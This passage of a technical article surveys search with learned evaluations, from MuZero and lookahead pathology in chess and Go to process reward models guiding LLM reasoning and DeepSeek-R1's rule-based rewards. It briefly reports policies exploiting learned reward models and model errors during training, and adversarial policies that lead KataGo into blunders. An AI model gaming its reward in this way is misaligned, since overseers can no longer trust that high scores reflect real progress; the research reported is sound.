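MuZero also uses this loss to train its value estimates, and the correction doesn't fully fix that training. Even if q is exactly 0.6, training compares the value of an outcome drawn from the model with the return from a separately drawn real outcome. The model may draw an open gate when the real gate is shut. The average target is 0.6 whichever gate the model draws, so the network learns that an open gate and a shut gate are worth the same. The corrected loss makes the average value right but doesn't ensure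 the right value for each state. Voelcker and colleagues therefore recommend using the corrected loss only to train the model, and training the value function with a standard method that compares each state with what follows it.

The original MuZero avoids the variance problem because its model is deterministic and so has no variance. Voelcker and colleagues also proved that, under certain continuity conditions, at least one deterministic model gives the right expected value one step ahead, even in a random environment. In the gate example, that model's hidden state would represent a gate that is "60 percent open" and have a value of 0.6.

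Such a model can still fail when the search looks past the random event. Suppose the last square also has a side exit that always pays 0.8. An agent that sees the gate will use it if it is open and take the exit if it is shut, which is worth 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.92 on average. Entering the corridor is then worth 0.81 × 0.92 = 0.745, more than the near payment. But a search that expands the averaged hidden state values the gate at 0.6 and the exit at 0.8, and must choose one action for both cases. It chooses the exit, which makes the corridor worth only 0.81 × 0.8 = 0.648, so the agent takes the near payment instead. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, still includes an exercise on why MuZero may fail in random environments unless its model is extended to represent chance. One such extension appeared in 2022, but Voelcker and colleagues note that it kept the loss unchanged.

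In experiments on small random environments, the corrected loss gave the most accurate values except when the environment was almost deterministic. The uncorrected MuZero-style loss did badly even in almost deterministic environments, because the models' predictions were very uncertain at the start of training. On harder simulated-robot tasks, the correction clearly helped a MuZero-style agent control a humanoid but made less difference for a dog. Using MuZero's loss to train both the model and the value function worked less well than training the value function separately. Models with built-in randomness beat deterministic ones on the dog tasks, although the simulator was deterministic. This is probably because randomness makes it harder for the agent to exploit the model's errors, an explanation that earlier work also supports. On the humanoid tasks, a deterministic model did best.

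## Can deeper search make play worse?

Chess and Go programs can search with the exact rules, but they still need a value estimate wherever they stop looking ahead. Programmers found early on that chess programs played better when they looked further ahead, and most assumed that this would hold for any game. According to Zuckerman et al., D. F. Beal and Dana Nau independently discovered around 1980 that in some games, a program that looks further ahead chooses worse moves, unless it can search to the end of the game. Researchers call this *lookahead pathology*.

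The early results concern minimax search, in which a program follows every sequence of moves to a fixed depth and scores the positions it reaches with an *evaluation function*. It passes the scores back up the tree, assuming that each player makes the move that scores best for them.

### How a 1 percent error grows

Suppose that every position offers two moves and that the game has no draws. A position is won for the player to move unless both successors are won for the opponent. In the standard model, the positions at the bottom of the tree are won or lost independently of one another. If w is the share of won positions, and it is the same at every level, then

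1 − w = w²

which gives w = 0.618. With a different share at the bottom, one side would have a forced win in nearly every tall tree.

Now suppose the evaluation function misjudges 1 percent of the positions at the bottom of the tree. One level up, the program misjudges a lost position if it misjudges either of the two successors, both of which are won for the opponent, so the error rate roughly doubles. About 76 percent of won positions have exactly one winning move, and the program overlooks the win if it misjudges the position after that move. The others have two winning moves, and the program overlooks the win only if it misjudges the positions after both. The error rate for won positions is therefore about 0.76 times the rate one level down.

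Errors in lost positions come from errors in won positions, and vice versa, so the error grows by a factor of 2 × 0.764, or 1.53, every two levels. That is about 1.24 per level, so an error of 1 percent becomes about 3.6 percent after six levels. Counting double mistakes as well lowers the figure to 3.4 percent, and the same calculation gives 11 percent after twelve levels and 26 percent after eighteen. Luštrek (2004), in *Minimax Pathology and Real-Number Minimax Model*, gives the equations for any number of moves per position and notes that the error tends towards 50 percent, which is no better than random guessing.

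An evaluation function that was more accurate further down the tree could compensate, but only if its error fell by at least about 19 percent with each extra level. Nau (1982), in *An Investigation of the Causes of Pathology in Games*, showed that even a large improvement near the end of the game may not be enough. He studied a game invented by the computer scientist Judea Pearl. The board is a grid of squares, each randomly marked 1 or 0. One player cuts the board in half vertically and discards a half, the other does the same horizontally, and they continue until one square is left. If it is a 1, whoever moved last wins. The evaluation function counts the 1s that remain.

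With 14 moves left and only one of the two options winning, a program that looked one move ahead chose correctly 60.1 percent of the time. Looking six moves ahead lowered this to 57.0 percent, and looking twelve ahead to 50.1 percent. This happened even though the evaluation function became much more accurate towards the end of the game. With three moves left, a program looking one move ahead chose correctly 95 percent of the time.

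### Why chess mostly escapes

Nau's result counts against the simplest explanation of why deeper search helps in chess, which is that evaluation functions become more accurate near the end of the game. He also notes that chess evaluation functions of the time were notoriously poor in endgames. He instead attributed the difference to the similarity between neighbouring chess positions. A player who is a rook ahead is usually still a rook ahead after any sensible move, while in Pearl's game the two halves of a board are independent.

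To test this, he kept the rules and the evaluation function but filled the board differently. He gave each move in the game tree a random value of +1 or −1 and made a final square a 1 if the values on the path to it added up to more than zero. Positions that shared most of their path therefore tended to have similar prospects. With 14 moves left, the share of correct choices now rose from 87.7 percent with a one-move search to 98.1 percent with a twelve-move search.

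The number of available moves matters too. In Nau (1983), in *Pathology on Game Trees Revisited, and an Alternative to Minimaxing*, the comparison is between looking one and five moves ahead with seven moves left:

| Game | Moves per position | Correct, looking one ahead | Correct, looking five ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent squares | 2 | 76.2% | 81.1% |
| Independent squares | 5 | 59.4% | 53.8% |
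| Related squares | 2 | 92.4% | 98.5% |
| Related squares | 5 | 96.9% | 99.8% |

Chess usually offers far more than five moves, so by this measure alone it ought to be badly affected.

Luštrek checked the resemblance between neighboring positions in a real chess program, Crafty. Across 450,000 positions from one game, the evaluations after a move clustered around the evaluation before it. But he came to doubt that this resemblance was essential to avoiding the pathology. *Pathology in heuristic search* (Luštrek, 2008) points out that the early models allowed only wins and losses, whereas real programs use a range of scores. If the current position is balanced, positions one move away are nearly balanced too, and a small error can change which side appears to be winning. Positions ten moves away are often clearly decided, so the same error rarely matters. An evaluation function with a constant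 error in points therefore makes fewer mistakes about who is winning as the search gets deeper, and in Luštrek's model this was enough to remove the pathology.

Pearl's third explanation, as Nau summarises it, is that real games contain traps that end the game early, and a search that reaches one gets an exact result instead of an estimate. When Pearl added such endings at random throughout his game trees, the pathology disappeared.

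These explanations are compatible, and chess has all three properties, so its success can't show which one matters most. The properties also don't fully protect against harm from deeper search. In *When is it better not to look ahead?*, Nau, Luštrek and colleagues (2010) found situations where looking further ahead made play worse in two chess endgames, a modified version of the board game kalah, and the 8-puzzle, a single-player sliding-tile puzzle.

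Minimax also contributes to the problem by treating estimates as exact. Suppose a player has two moves, which give the opponent a 0.6 and a 0.7 chance of having a won position. Minimax considers only the better move and gives the player a 0.4 chance. If the estimates are independent, the chance that at least one move wins is 1 − 0.6 × 0.7, or 0.58. Nau found that combining estimates this way avoided the pathology in Pearl's game and produced correct choices significantly more often, but it won only marginally more games than minimax in a 3,200-game tournament between the two.

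### Averages that hide the winning move

Monte Carlo tree search averages the results of its simulations instead of taking the best score at each level. *Lookahead Pathology in Monte-Carlo Tree Search* (Nguyen and Ramanujan, 2022) found that this averaging can produce its own form of pathology, in which more search makes play worse.

They invented a family of two-player games in which a player with a won position always has at least one move that keeps the win. Each other move loses the win with a fixed probability, called the *critical rate*. At a critical rate of 0, no move is a mistake, and at 1, every won position has a single winning move. To see whether positions with so few good moves occur in practice, they analysed chess positions with the engine Stockfish. In about 40 to 50 percent of them, more than nine-tenths of the alternatives to the best move changed the result.

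They then ran UCT, the common variant of MCTS, with between 10 and 100,000 simulations per decision. To imitate a realistic evaluation function, they drew scores from the distributions of Stockfish's scores for won and lost chess positions. Each setting covered 500 games. At a critical rate of 1, more search led to worse decisions in every setting, regardless of the number of moves per position or how strongly UCT favoured exploring rarely visited moves. At 0.9, this happened mainly with many moves per position and strong exploration. At 0.5, it almost never happened.

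With strong exploration, the pathology appeared even when UCT received the true value of every position. A game with two moves per position and a critical rate of 1 shows how this can happen. The table gives the share of positions won for the player choosing the move, at each level below the right move and below the wrong one.

| Further moves | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
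| After the right move | 100% | 100% | 50% | 75% | 37.5% | 68.8% |
| After the wrong move | 0% | 50% | 25% | 62.5% | 31.3% | 65.6% |

The gap halves at each level while the number of positions doubles, so the right move leads by exactly one won position per level. After twenty full levels, it leads by 20 positions out of about a million. If UCT has explored only half of the next level, chance differences in which positions it visited can shift the count by hundreds, so the average gives almost no information about which first move is better. A minimax search with the same true values would have chosen correctly after looking one move ahead.

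Nguyen and Ramanujan proved that the pathology must occur at a critical rate of 1 if UCT's exploration constant is at least √(N³/(2 log N)), where N is the number of positions searched. For a search of 100 positions, this threshold is about 330, far above the values that designers normally use, but the experiments showed the effect at much lower settings. UCT finds the best move if given unlimited time, but its decisions can get worse between 100 and 10,000 simulations.

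The games are artificial, and Nguyen and Ramanujan leave open whether deeper search also makes play worse in real ones. UCT showed little sign of the problem in Pearl's game. AlphaZero-style programs should also be less susceptible, because a policy prior narrows their search, but the experiments did not include one. Plotting decision quality against search budget in the intended domain can show whether a larger budget helps before anyone relies on it.

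### A better evaluation for the same search

Learned evaluations and deep search have worked very well together in ordinary play. DeepMind's AlphaZero learned its evaluation entirely from games against itself and beat Stockfish, then one of the strongest chess programs, which used a hand-written evaluation function.

Stockfish provides a cleaner test because its developers added a learned evaluation to an existing search in 2020. Stockfish's *Introducing NNUE Evaluation* describes the old evaluation as a set of chess concepts that experts wrote and tuned. The new one is a small neural network trained on the evaluations of millions of positions, each searched to a moderate depth. The network can therefore approximate the result of such a search without running one, and the next search starts from these better estimates. MuZero's training uses search results in a similar way.

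Copeland reports in *Stockfish Absorbs NNUE, Claims 100 Elo Point Improvement* that the network roughly halved the number of positions the program examined per second. The program still gained more than 80 Elo points in a test of 60,000 fast games, so better evaluation at the edge of the search tree helped more than the extra positions would have. A lead of 80 points corresponds to an expected score of about 61 percent, counting a draw as half a win.

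*Stockfish 12 Released, 130 Elo Points Stronger* reports that the full release was about 130 Elo points stronger than its predecessor, which corresponds to scoring about 68 percent against it. It attributes the gain to the network and related tuning of the rest of the program, so the network alone may not account for all of it. The gain is in playing strength against other engines, and the network did not have to be accurate about positions that such games never reach.

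### Blunders that search did not catch

An opponent can look for those positions deliberately. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained programs solely to beat KataGo, then the state-of-the-art Go program. Their programs won more than 97 percent of games against KataGo at settings that make it stronger than any human. They won by leading KataGo into positions where it made serious blunders, rather than by playing good Go.

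The same attack also worked on other superhuman Go programs without further training. Human experts could learn it and consistently beat the programs without a computer's help. Wang and colleagues also tested versions of KataGo that had trained against the attack, which dates from 2022. The core vulnerability was still there, so some extra training data would not have been enough to fix it.

This failure differs from lookahead pathology because KataGo's search failed to prevent the blunders but didn't cause them. Search corrects a wrong evaluation only if the mistake becomes visible within the moves searched. If a network misjudges a whole class of positions, the positions a few moves later probably belong to the same class, and the search passes the same misjudgement back up the tree. The similarity between neighbouring positions that protects chess from Nau's pathology doesn't help in that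 case, because the errors are similar too.

KataGo's playing strength could not have revealed the problem, because normal opponents rarely steer towards such positions. Best-of-N differs from Go in that the developer's own search, rather than an opponent, finds such rare flaws.

### When the highest-scoring translation is empty

In machine translation, a program's own search can be the safeguard. Neural translation systems of the late 2010s gave each possible translation a probability, and most used beam search to look for a probable one. A bad translation could mean that the network had scored it too highly or that beam search had missed a better one. Beam search seemed the more likely cause because it explores only a tiny fraction of the possible translations.

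In *On NMT Search Errors and Model Errors*, Stahlberg and Byrne (2019) separated the two causes with an algorithm that always finds the highest-scoring translation. A translation's score is the product of the probabilities of its words, so it can only fall as the translation gets longer. The algorithm can therefore discard any partial translation that already scores below the best complete one found so far. It is too slow for practical use, but they used it to show that beam search missed the highest-scoring translation for more than half of the sentences, and that this translation was often empty.

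A translation system can score an empty translation above a good one. If it gives each word of a good 20-word translation a probability of 0.7, the whole translation has a probability of about 0.0008. If it also gives a probability of 0.001 to stopping before the first word, the empty translation scores higher. Beam search with a narrow beam usually discards the empty translation at the first step, because many words have a higher probability than stopping, but an exhaustive search returns it.

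Translation quality also declined when engineers merely widened the beam, as the survey *Neural Machine Translation* (2019) shows for an English–German system. The system's BLEU score, which measures overlap with human translations, peaked at a beam size of 10. With wider beams, the network gave its outputs higher scores, but they became shorter than the human translations. The system's designers were relying on a search too weak to find the outputs that the network scored highest.

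Two years later, *Digging Errors in NMT* (2021) still described the empty output as often the most probable one. It proposed examining a group of top-ranked translations instead of only the first, so that researchers could judge the network separately from the search. These results concern dedicated translation networks and don't establish how often today's language models would give an empty answer the highest probability. However, wider search has also lowered accuracy in some language-model reasoning experiments.

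## Does tree search on learned scores help language models reason?

A language model needs a way to score partial solutions if it is to search through a maths problem as a chess program searches through a game. Process reward models (PRMs) provide these scores, and researchers have used them to guide both beam search and MCTS through chains of reasoning steps.

Best-of-N and majority voting usually take much less compute than tree search, so tree search has to beat them, not just a single attempt. Majority voting returns the most common final answer among several complete solutions and needs no score.

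### Training a model to score steps

A process reward model (PRM) usually starts out as an ordinary language model. In the standard method, which Gan, Zhou and colleagues (2026) describe in *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation*, developers train it on solutions whose steps are labeled 1 if the reasoning so far is valid and 0 if it isn't. If the model gives a step a probability q of being valid, the loss is −log q when the label is 1 and −log(1 − q) when it is 0. At q = 0.9, the loss is 0.11 for a label of 1 and 2.30 for a label of 0, so training penalizes confident mistakes most heavily.

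The people who labeled PRM800K, a widely used dataset, stopped at the first error in each solution. If a PRM is trained on it, its training data has no examples of a model noticing an error and correcting it, which newer models can do. Human labels are also expensive. *Adaptive Uncertainty-Aware Tree Search for Robust Reasoning* (2026) describes how a method called Math-Shepherd avoids them by generating several continuations from each step and scoring the step by the share that reach the known answer. Other developers ask a language model to judge each step.

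Math-Shepherd's labels estimate a value function, the chance that a particular policy will succeed if it continues from a given step, rather than the step's validity. A faulty step can therefore get a high label because the policy tends to repair it. A sound step can also get a low label if the policy rarely succeeds from there. If it reaches the answer only 5 percent of the time, eight continuations will all fail in 66 percent of cases, and the step will get a label of 0. The survey *The Periodic Table of LLM Reasoning* (2026) lists this kind of bias among the known pitfalls of PRM training. One remedy is to keep only the labels on which different labelling methods agree.

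### Why step scores have to be better

Tree search relies on scores at every step, so it has more chances to go wrong than best-of-N, which scores only finished answers. If a beam search has a 5 percent chance of discarding its last good path at each step, it will still have a good path after ten steps about 60 percent of the time, and after twenty steps about 36 percent.

Half-written solutions are also harder to judge, since a mistake may show only in later steps. *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* gives an example in which the score is correct but arrives one step late. A method that uses these scores to choose each step and never backtracks does no better than the unguided reference policy. The paper's algorithm, VGB, sometimes deletes the latest step, with a probability that depends on the scores, so a late score can still have some effect. The paper proves that, for a broad class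 of scoring errors, this backtracking keeps the errors from building up as the output gets longer. The experiments were on small tasks, such as generating correctly nested brackets and writing test cases for Python code.

### How accurate is accurate enough?

Chen, White and colleagues (2024), in *When is Tree Search Useful for LLM Planning?*, controlled the accuracy of the score directly. They had CodeLlama, a 13-billion-parameter model, write database queries, as well as short Python programs to solve school-level word problems from GSM8K. Their simulated scorer had access to the right result and returned the true score with a chosen probability, and the reverse otherwise.

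With a probability of 0.8 or below, tree search always did worse than sampling complete programs and keeping the best. At 0.9 it improved sharply and overtook sampling. Tree search was also at least 10 to 20 times slower, mainly because it completed each partial program several times to score it. Chen and colleagues had tried having language models score partial programs directly, but the models did this poorly in preliminary tests.

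The scoring method helps to explain the steep rise, because each step received the highest score of any completion that began with it. If a bad step has five wrong completions and the scorer is right 80 percent of the time, at least one of the five gets an undeserved high score in 67 percent of cases. At 90 percent accuracy this falls to 41 percent. The search makes such a comparison at every step, so the optimiser's curse applies repeatedly.

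Real scorers in 2024 mostly fell short of this standard. GPT-4 Turbo picked the correct program from a pair 76 percent of the time on the database tasks, but 94 percent of the time on GSM8K. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), another survey, still gives 90 percent accuracy as a requirement for MCTS. This is doubtful as a general rule, because the simulated errors were random, whereas a trained model tends to make the same mistake on similar steps. A search that averages scores instead of taking the maximum would also have a different threshold.

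### Searching harder on hard problems

In *Scaling Flaws of Verifier-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning*, Yu, Li and Wang (2025) varied the amount of search guided by trained scorers. They tested Mistral and DeepSeekMath, both with 7 billion parameters, on GSM8K and on MATH, a set of competition problems. One scorer was a PRM trained on Math-Shepherd labels. The other was an outcome value model (OVM), which learns from final answers alone to predict whether a partial solution will succeed. The beam search drew eight candidates for each path it kept.

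They compared the searches with repeated sampling, which generates the same number of complete solutions independently. They measured *coverage*, the share of problems with at least one correct solution. The table shows search's coverage minus that of repeated sampling, in percentage points, on MATH with DeepSeekMath.

| Difficulty | PRM, 1 solution | PRM, 32 solutions | OVM, 1 solution | OVM, 32 solutions |
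|---|---|---|---|---|
| Level 1 | +8.5 | −11.6 | +11.6 | −3.1 |
| Level 2 | +18.9 | −24.4 | +23.0 | −6.0 |
| Level 3 | +12.1 | −42.5 | +21.3 | −15.6 |
| Level 4 | +13.5 | −43.8 | +17.7 | −19.3 |
| Level 5 | +2.5 | −37.8 | +7.0 | −23.9 |

Search helped when it could return only one solution but fell far behind when both methods could return 32. The gap was generally larger on harder problems, where people most want search to help. When Yu and colleagues left level 5 problems out of training, OVM-guided search trailed by 32.8 points on that level, compared with 23.9 when those problems were included.

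A little arithmetic shows why hard problems suffer. If one solution in twenty is correct, 32 independent attempts include a correct one 81 percent of the time. Beam search throws away seven-eighths of its candidates at each step. If the scorer ranks all the sound ones low, the 32 solutions that survive are all wrong. In a closer look at OVM-guided search, Yu and colleagues attributed between 77 and 89 percent of the failures to this kind of pruning. (They counted a partial solution as sound if any of 4 or 16 continuations reached the right answer, so some lucky guesses will have slipped in.)

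Coverage is a demanding standard for search. It matters directly when a proof checker or a full set of tests can pick out the correct solution. A student who wants one answer to a homework question can't use a correct solution mixed in with 31 wrong ones, so search's early lead may matter more to that student. Yu and colleagues also suspect that noisy labels weakened their PRM.

Two simple changes improved selection with the OVM. Choosing candidates at random, with better odds for higher scores, raised the share of selection stages that kept a sound path by 1.6 to 11.8 percentage points. Completing each candidate once and scoring the finished solution with the same OVM raised that share by 1.7 to 6.0 points. The second result fits the idea that the OVM is more reliable on finished solutions than on partial ones.

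### Seven points that nobody collects

*Limits of PRM-Guided Tree Search for Mathematical Reasoning with LLMs* (Cinquin, Pleiss and Kristiadi, 2025) measured whether the method returned a correct solution, whereas Yu and colleagues measured whether one existed. The paper tested Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct and its matching PRM on 23 sets of maths problems.

| Method | Mean accuracy |
|---|---|
| At least one of eight solutions correct | 79.8% |
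| Best-of-8, by the score after the last step | 72.7% |
| Beam search with four paths | 71.9% |
| Best of six candidates at each step | 71.6% |
| Majority vote among eight | 71.4% |
| MCTS | 71.2% |
| Greedy best-first search | 46.0% |

The first row requires knowing the answer, so it isn't a usable method, but it shows that the model wrote a correct solution about seven points more often than best-of-8 selected one. Beam search and MCTS were statistically indistinguishable from best-of-8 but generated many more tokens. Greedy best-first search depends on the step scores more than the other methods do, because it always extends the highest-scoring partial solution in the tree and stops at the first one it completes.

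The correlation between the PRM's score and the correctness of the final answer was about 0.5 near the end of a solution and about 0.37 ten steps earlier. Cinquin and colleagues take this as a sign that the PRM is less reliable at steps further from the answer. But some of the decline is unavoidable. Ten steps from the end, the result still depends on steps the model hasn't written, so even a perfect estimate of the chance of success would correlate less with correctness.

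The greedy searches are better evidence against the step scores than MCTS, which completed each partial solution and used only the scores of the finished ones. If the PRM ranked steps well, a greedy search should improve with more candidates, but offering 20 at each step instead of 6 changed accuracy from 71.6 to 71.2 percent. These results come from one model and one PRM, and the PRM was noticeably worse on problem sets unlike the two it had trained on.

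### The same scores with a different selection rule

So far, the scorer seems to be the problem. In *Revisiting Tree Search for LLMs*, Ugadiarov, Kuratov and colleagues (2026) kept the scorer fixed and changed the search. They trained Llama2-7B on GSM8K, trained a value network on the model's attempts, and ran an AlphaZero-style MCTS with increasing search budgets. They then replaced the rule for choosing what to explore, naming the new method ReSCALE.

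| Tokens per problem | AlphaZero-style search | ReSCALE |
|---|---|---|
| 500–2,000 | 56.0% | 55.1% |
| 6,000–8,000 | 56.7% | 57.9% |
| 16,000–18,000 | 53.6% | 58.4% |

The AlphaZero-style rule gives most of its simulations to steps that look good early, and favours the step with the most visits. Ugadiarov and colleagues found that in failed searches, a few steps received most of the visits while possibly better ones went almost unexplored. A larger search budget made the imbalance worse.

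ReSCALE uses *sequential halving* to choose each step. With eight candidate steps and 24 simulations, it first gives each candidate one simulation and drops the worse half. The remaining four get two simulations each, then the last two get four each, and ReSCALE chooses the better one. This schedule prevents the search from using all 24 simulations on one candidate because of a weak early estimate. ReSCALE also adds random noise when it picks the candidates. In a separate test, ReSCALE reached 60.1 percent accuracy. Removing sequential halving lowered accuracy by 4.7 points, and removing the noise lowered it by 1.7.

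Both searches used the same value network, so the 4.8-point difference between them at the largest budget comes from the search. This resembles the lookahead pathology that Nguyen and Ramanujan found in artificial games.

The claim that ReSCALE keeps improving with budget is less well supported than the claim that it avoids the decline. Its gain from the middle budget to the largest was half a point, less than the typical spread of about one point between settings. Its best single setting fell from 60.2 to 59.7 percent. The model is also weak by later standards. In *Fixing the Broken Compass*, Li, Cao and colleagues (2025) report that Qwen2.5-3B, which is less than half the size, solves 78 percent of GSM8K in one attempt.

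The value network also had an easier task than the PRM that Cinquin and colleagues tested, because it had learned from the same policy's attempts at the same kind of problem. With it, even the small tree searches beat best-of-32, which reached 53.4 percent. The lead was far larger on Game24, a puzzle about combining four numbers to make 24. ReSCALE reached 85.3 percent there, compared with 54.1 percent for best-of-32. One wrong operation in Game24 can make the target unreachable, so dropping bad first steps early saves a lot of computation.

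A better selection rule can keep a search from skipping good options, but it can't do much for a sound solution that the value network keeps scoring low. This seems to have happened in many of the failures that Yu and colleagues studied. Their random selection helped because it kept some low-scoring paths in the search.

### Wrong answers that appear once

Li and colleagues studied which wrong solutions reward models score above correct ones, using Qwen2.5-3B and Llama3.1-8B on problems from MATH. As the number of sampled solutions grew, the reward models more often switched from a correct solution to a wrong one. The highest-scoring wrong solution usually had a final answer that appeared fewer than five times among the samples.

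Their explanation is that a reward model learns from a limited set of correct and incorrect solutions, so rare mistakes are unlike those it was trained on. If so, this is a milder version of the problem with rare flawed answers in the earlier best-of-N example. The frequencies alone don't prove this, because when a model makes many different mistakes, most wrong answers are rare, and one of them will often score highest by chance. But Li and colleagues also found that raising the sampling temperature, which makes solutions more varied, made best-of-N worse well before it reduced coverage, which supports their explanation.

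Best-of-32 also did worse than a majority vote on easy questions and better on hard ones. If a model answers a question correctly nine times in ten, the vote is almost always right, so a reward model has little to correct and may select a wrong answer instead. If the correct answer is in the minority, the vote fails, but a reward model can still select the correct answer.

Li and colleagues designed CRISP to reduce the influence of rare answers. It groups complete solutions by their final answer and adds up the scores in each group. If six solutions give the answer 12 and each scores 0.6, the group's total is 3.6, which beats a single solution with the answer 7 and a score of 0.95. CRISP then reuses the opening steps of high-scoring solutions to start the next round. The table shows its accuracy on MATH.

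| Method | Qwen2.5-3B | Llama3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 64% | 57% |
| Best-of-N with a PRM | 61% | 62% |
| Weighted best-of-N with a PRM | 60% | 62% |
| MCTS with a PRM | 71% | 57% |
| Beam search | 73% | 56% |
| CRISP with a PRM | 76% | 67% |

Like CRISP, weighted best-of-N adds up the scores of matching answers, but it did no better than plain best-of-N, so much of CRISP's advantage probably comes from reusing the opening steps. This reuse makes CRISP a kind of tree search too, but it scores only complete solutions.

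Beam search beat best-of-N by 12 points with one model and trailed it by 6 with the other. The PRM was built on a Qwen2.5 model and may have scored Qwen's solutions more accurately. That can't fully explain the difference, because Cinquin and colleagues also paired a Qwen model with a Qwen PRM and found no gain. Developers can't assume that a result for one model will hold for another.

### How wide a beam can a scorer support?

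*More Test-Time Compute Can Hurt* offers a formula for this. Suppose that one of n candidates is correct and its true quality exceeds that of the others by Δ. The scorer adds independent normal noise with a standard deviation of σ to every candidate. The highest-scoring wrong candidate then gets an average boost of roughly σ√(2 log(n − 1)) from the selection alone. Setting this boost equal to Δ gives the largest useful number of candidates:

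n = 1 + exp(Δ²/2σ²)

In the paper's version of beam search, a beam of width k produces k² candidates at each step, so the widest useful beam is √n, rounded down. This width is 1 when Δ equals σ, which means no search. It rises to 2 when Δ is 2σ and to 9 when Δ is 3σ, so a modest improvement in the scorer allows a much wider beam.

The experiments used 5,975 questions in ten subjects, including medicine and logic, with beams up to width 4. The researchers compared a PRM with *perplexity*, a measure of how improbable a text is under the model that wrote it.

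| Model | Perplexity, width 1 | Perplexity, width 4 | PRM, width 1 | PRM, width 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 71.3% | 71.4% | 71.7% | 75.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 59.7% | 54.3% | 59.2% | 65.4% |
| Mistral-7B | 42.4% | 38.5% | 42.3% | 51.2% |

These are some of the clearest gains reported for PRM-guided search, and they extend well beyond maths. But the baseline is a single attempt, whereas the search at width 4 generates 16 candidates at every step. The paper doesn't report how best-of-16 or a majority vote would have performed.

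The formula also describes what the paper calls a worst case, which limits what it can explain. It assumes that exactly one candidate is correct no matter how many the search draws, so every extra candidate is wrong. If correct candidates keep appearing at a steady rate, independent noise makes a wide search wasteful but not harmful, as in the best-of-N example with noise alone. The losses under perplexity therefore suggest a systematic error, such as a preference for fluent but mistaken steps. The paper's practical advice, which doesn't depend on the formula, is to try width 2 on a small set of problems and go no wider if it doesn't beat width 1.

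### Where tree search pays

In their survey *When LLM Meets Tree Search* (August 2026), Wei, Zhang and colleagues conclude that tree search works best when the finished result can be checked reliably, for example against a numerical answer or a set of program tests. They report typical gains of 10 to 40 percent over greedy decoding in such domains, and only marginal gains in open-ended writing. Greedy decoding is a single attempt in which the model always picks the most probable next token, so these figures don't show whether tree search beats best-of-N either. Where scores are only weakly related to correctness, Wei and colleagues recommend choosing among complete answers or taking a vote among a few of them.

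*Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally* contains the best-known favourable comparison. According to the summary in *Adaptive Uncertainty-Aware Tree Search for Robust Reasoning*, a search that adapted its budget to each problem could beat a model 14 times larger, using a quarter of the extra computation that best-of-N needed. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* recommends beam search for hard questions on a small budget. This partly matches the table from Yu and colleagues, where search with a single solution helped most on problems of medium difficulty and, for the PRM, least on the hardest.

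Published gains are hard to compare because papers count computation differently. Wei and colleagues suggest estimating the computation for each problem as twice the number of parameters times the number of tokens, calculated separately for the policy and the scorer, then adding the two results and the computation for any final check. If a 7-billion-parameter PRM reads every token that a 7-billion-parameter policy writes, the total is about double an estimate based on the policy's tokens alone.

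Better scorers are still appearing. Gan and colleagues designed one that allows for corrected mistakes. For each step it estimates a probability α that the step breaks valid reasoning and a probability β that it repairs faulty reasoning. If p is the probability that the reasoning was valid before the step, then afterwards it is

p(1 − α) + (1 − p)β

If a probable error has lowered p to 0.2, a correction with α = 0.05 and β = 0.9 raises it to 0.91. The final probability depends on every earlier step, so easy-to-collect labels for final answers can also help train the step scores.

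In beam search, this scorer did 5.6 percent better on average than Qwen2.5-Math-PRM, which Cinquin and colleagues had found inadequate. The new scorer had a newer base model, which may account for some of the difference. The comparison is also between two scorers, so it doesn't show whether search beats best-of-N. Nearly all the language models that the studies in this section paired with search had between 3 and 14 billion parameters, so it is unclear how much tree search would add to a large reasoning model that already revises its own work.

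Search may be more useful for producing training data than for answering questions directly, much as MuZero gained most from planning during training. *The Periodic Table of LLM Reasoning* describes ReST-MCTS, which uses tree search to find good solutions and then trains both the policy and the reward model on them, without human labels. ReST-MCTS outperformed best-of-N and an earlier self-training method. However, DeepSeek abandoned its tree-search experiments while developing its reasoning model R1.

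## When do rule-based checks train better than learned rewards?

After giving up on tree search, DeepSeek used a much simpler score to train R1 to reason. A program checked each final answer, and training made the reasoning behind correct answers more probable. Researchers call this method *reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards* (RLVR) and the checking program a *verifier*. The method suits maths problems with known answers and code that can be run against tests.

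### How a pass or a fail changes the policy

For each question, the policy writes a group of answers, and the verifier gives a reward r of 1 to those that pass and 0 to the rest. R1's learning algorithm, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), then calculates for each answer

A = (r − the group's mean reward) / the standard deviation of the group's rewards

It adjusts the policy to make answers with a positive A more probable and answers with a negative A less probable.

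If 4 answers out of 16 pass, each passing answer gets an A of 1.73 and each failing answer gets −0.58. If only one passes, it gets 3.87, so a rare success has a larger effect. If all 16 pass or all 16 fail, every A is 0 and the policy learns nothing from the question. When a policy solves a question only 1 percent of the time, 85 percent of its groups contain no success. The method therefore needs a policy that already succeeds sometimes.

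### What DeepSeek checked by rule

*DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang et al., 2025) describes how DeepSeek trained two models. *Nature* published it in September 2025 as *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*.

The first model, R1-Zero, learned from rules alone. An accuracy rule compared the model's final answer to a maths problem with the known result, or ran its code against test cases. A format rule rewarded the model for putting its reasoning between fixed markers. The two rules had equal weight, and neither scored the reasoning. Training lasted 10,400 steps, each with 16 answers to each of 32 questions. Accuracy on the 2024 AIME, a maths competition for high-school students, rose from 15.6 to 77.9 percent. The model's solutions also grew longer and more often included checks of its own work.

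DeepSeek said it didn't use neural reward models to train reasoning because it had seen policies exploit them during large-scale training, and because retraining them to keep up takes computing power and complicates the process. Its paper doesn't report a matching run in which a learned reward scored the same maths problems, so it shows that rules were enough but not how much worse a learned reward would have done.

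The rules also did not measure qualities that users care about. R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and sometimes switched between English and Chinese. For the second model, R1, DeepSeek added a rule that rewarded the share of words in the intended language. This kept the language consistent but slightly lowered performance on a coding test.

### Where DeepSeek kept learned rewards

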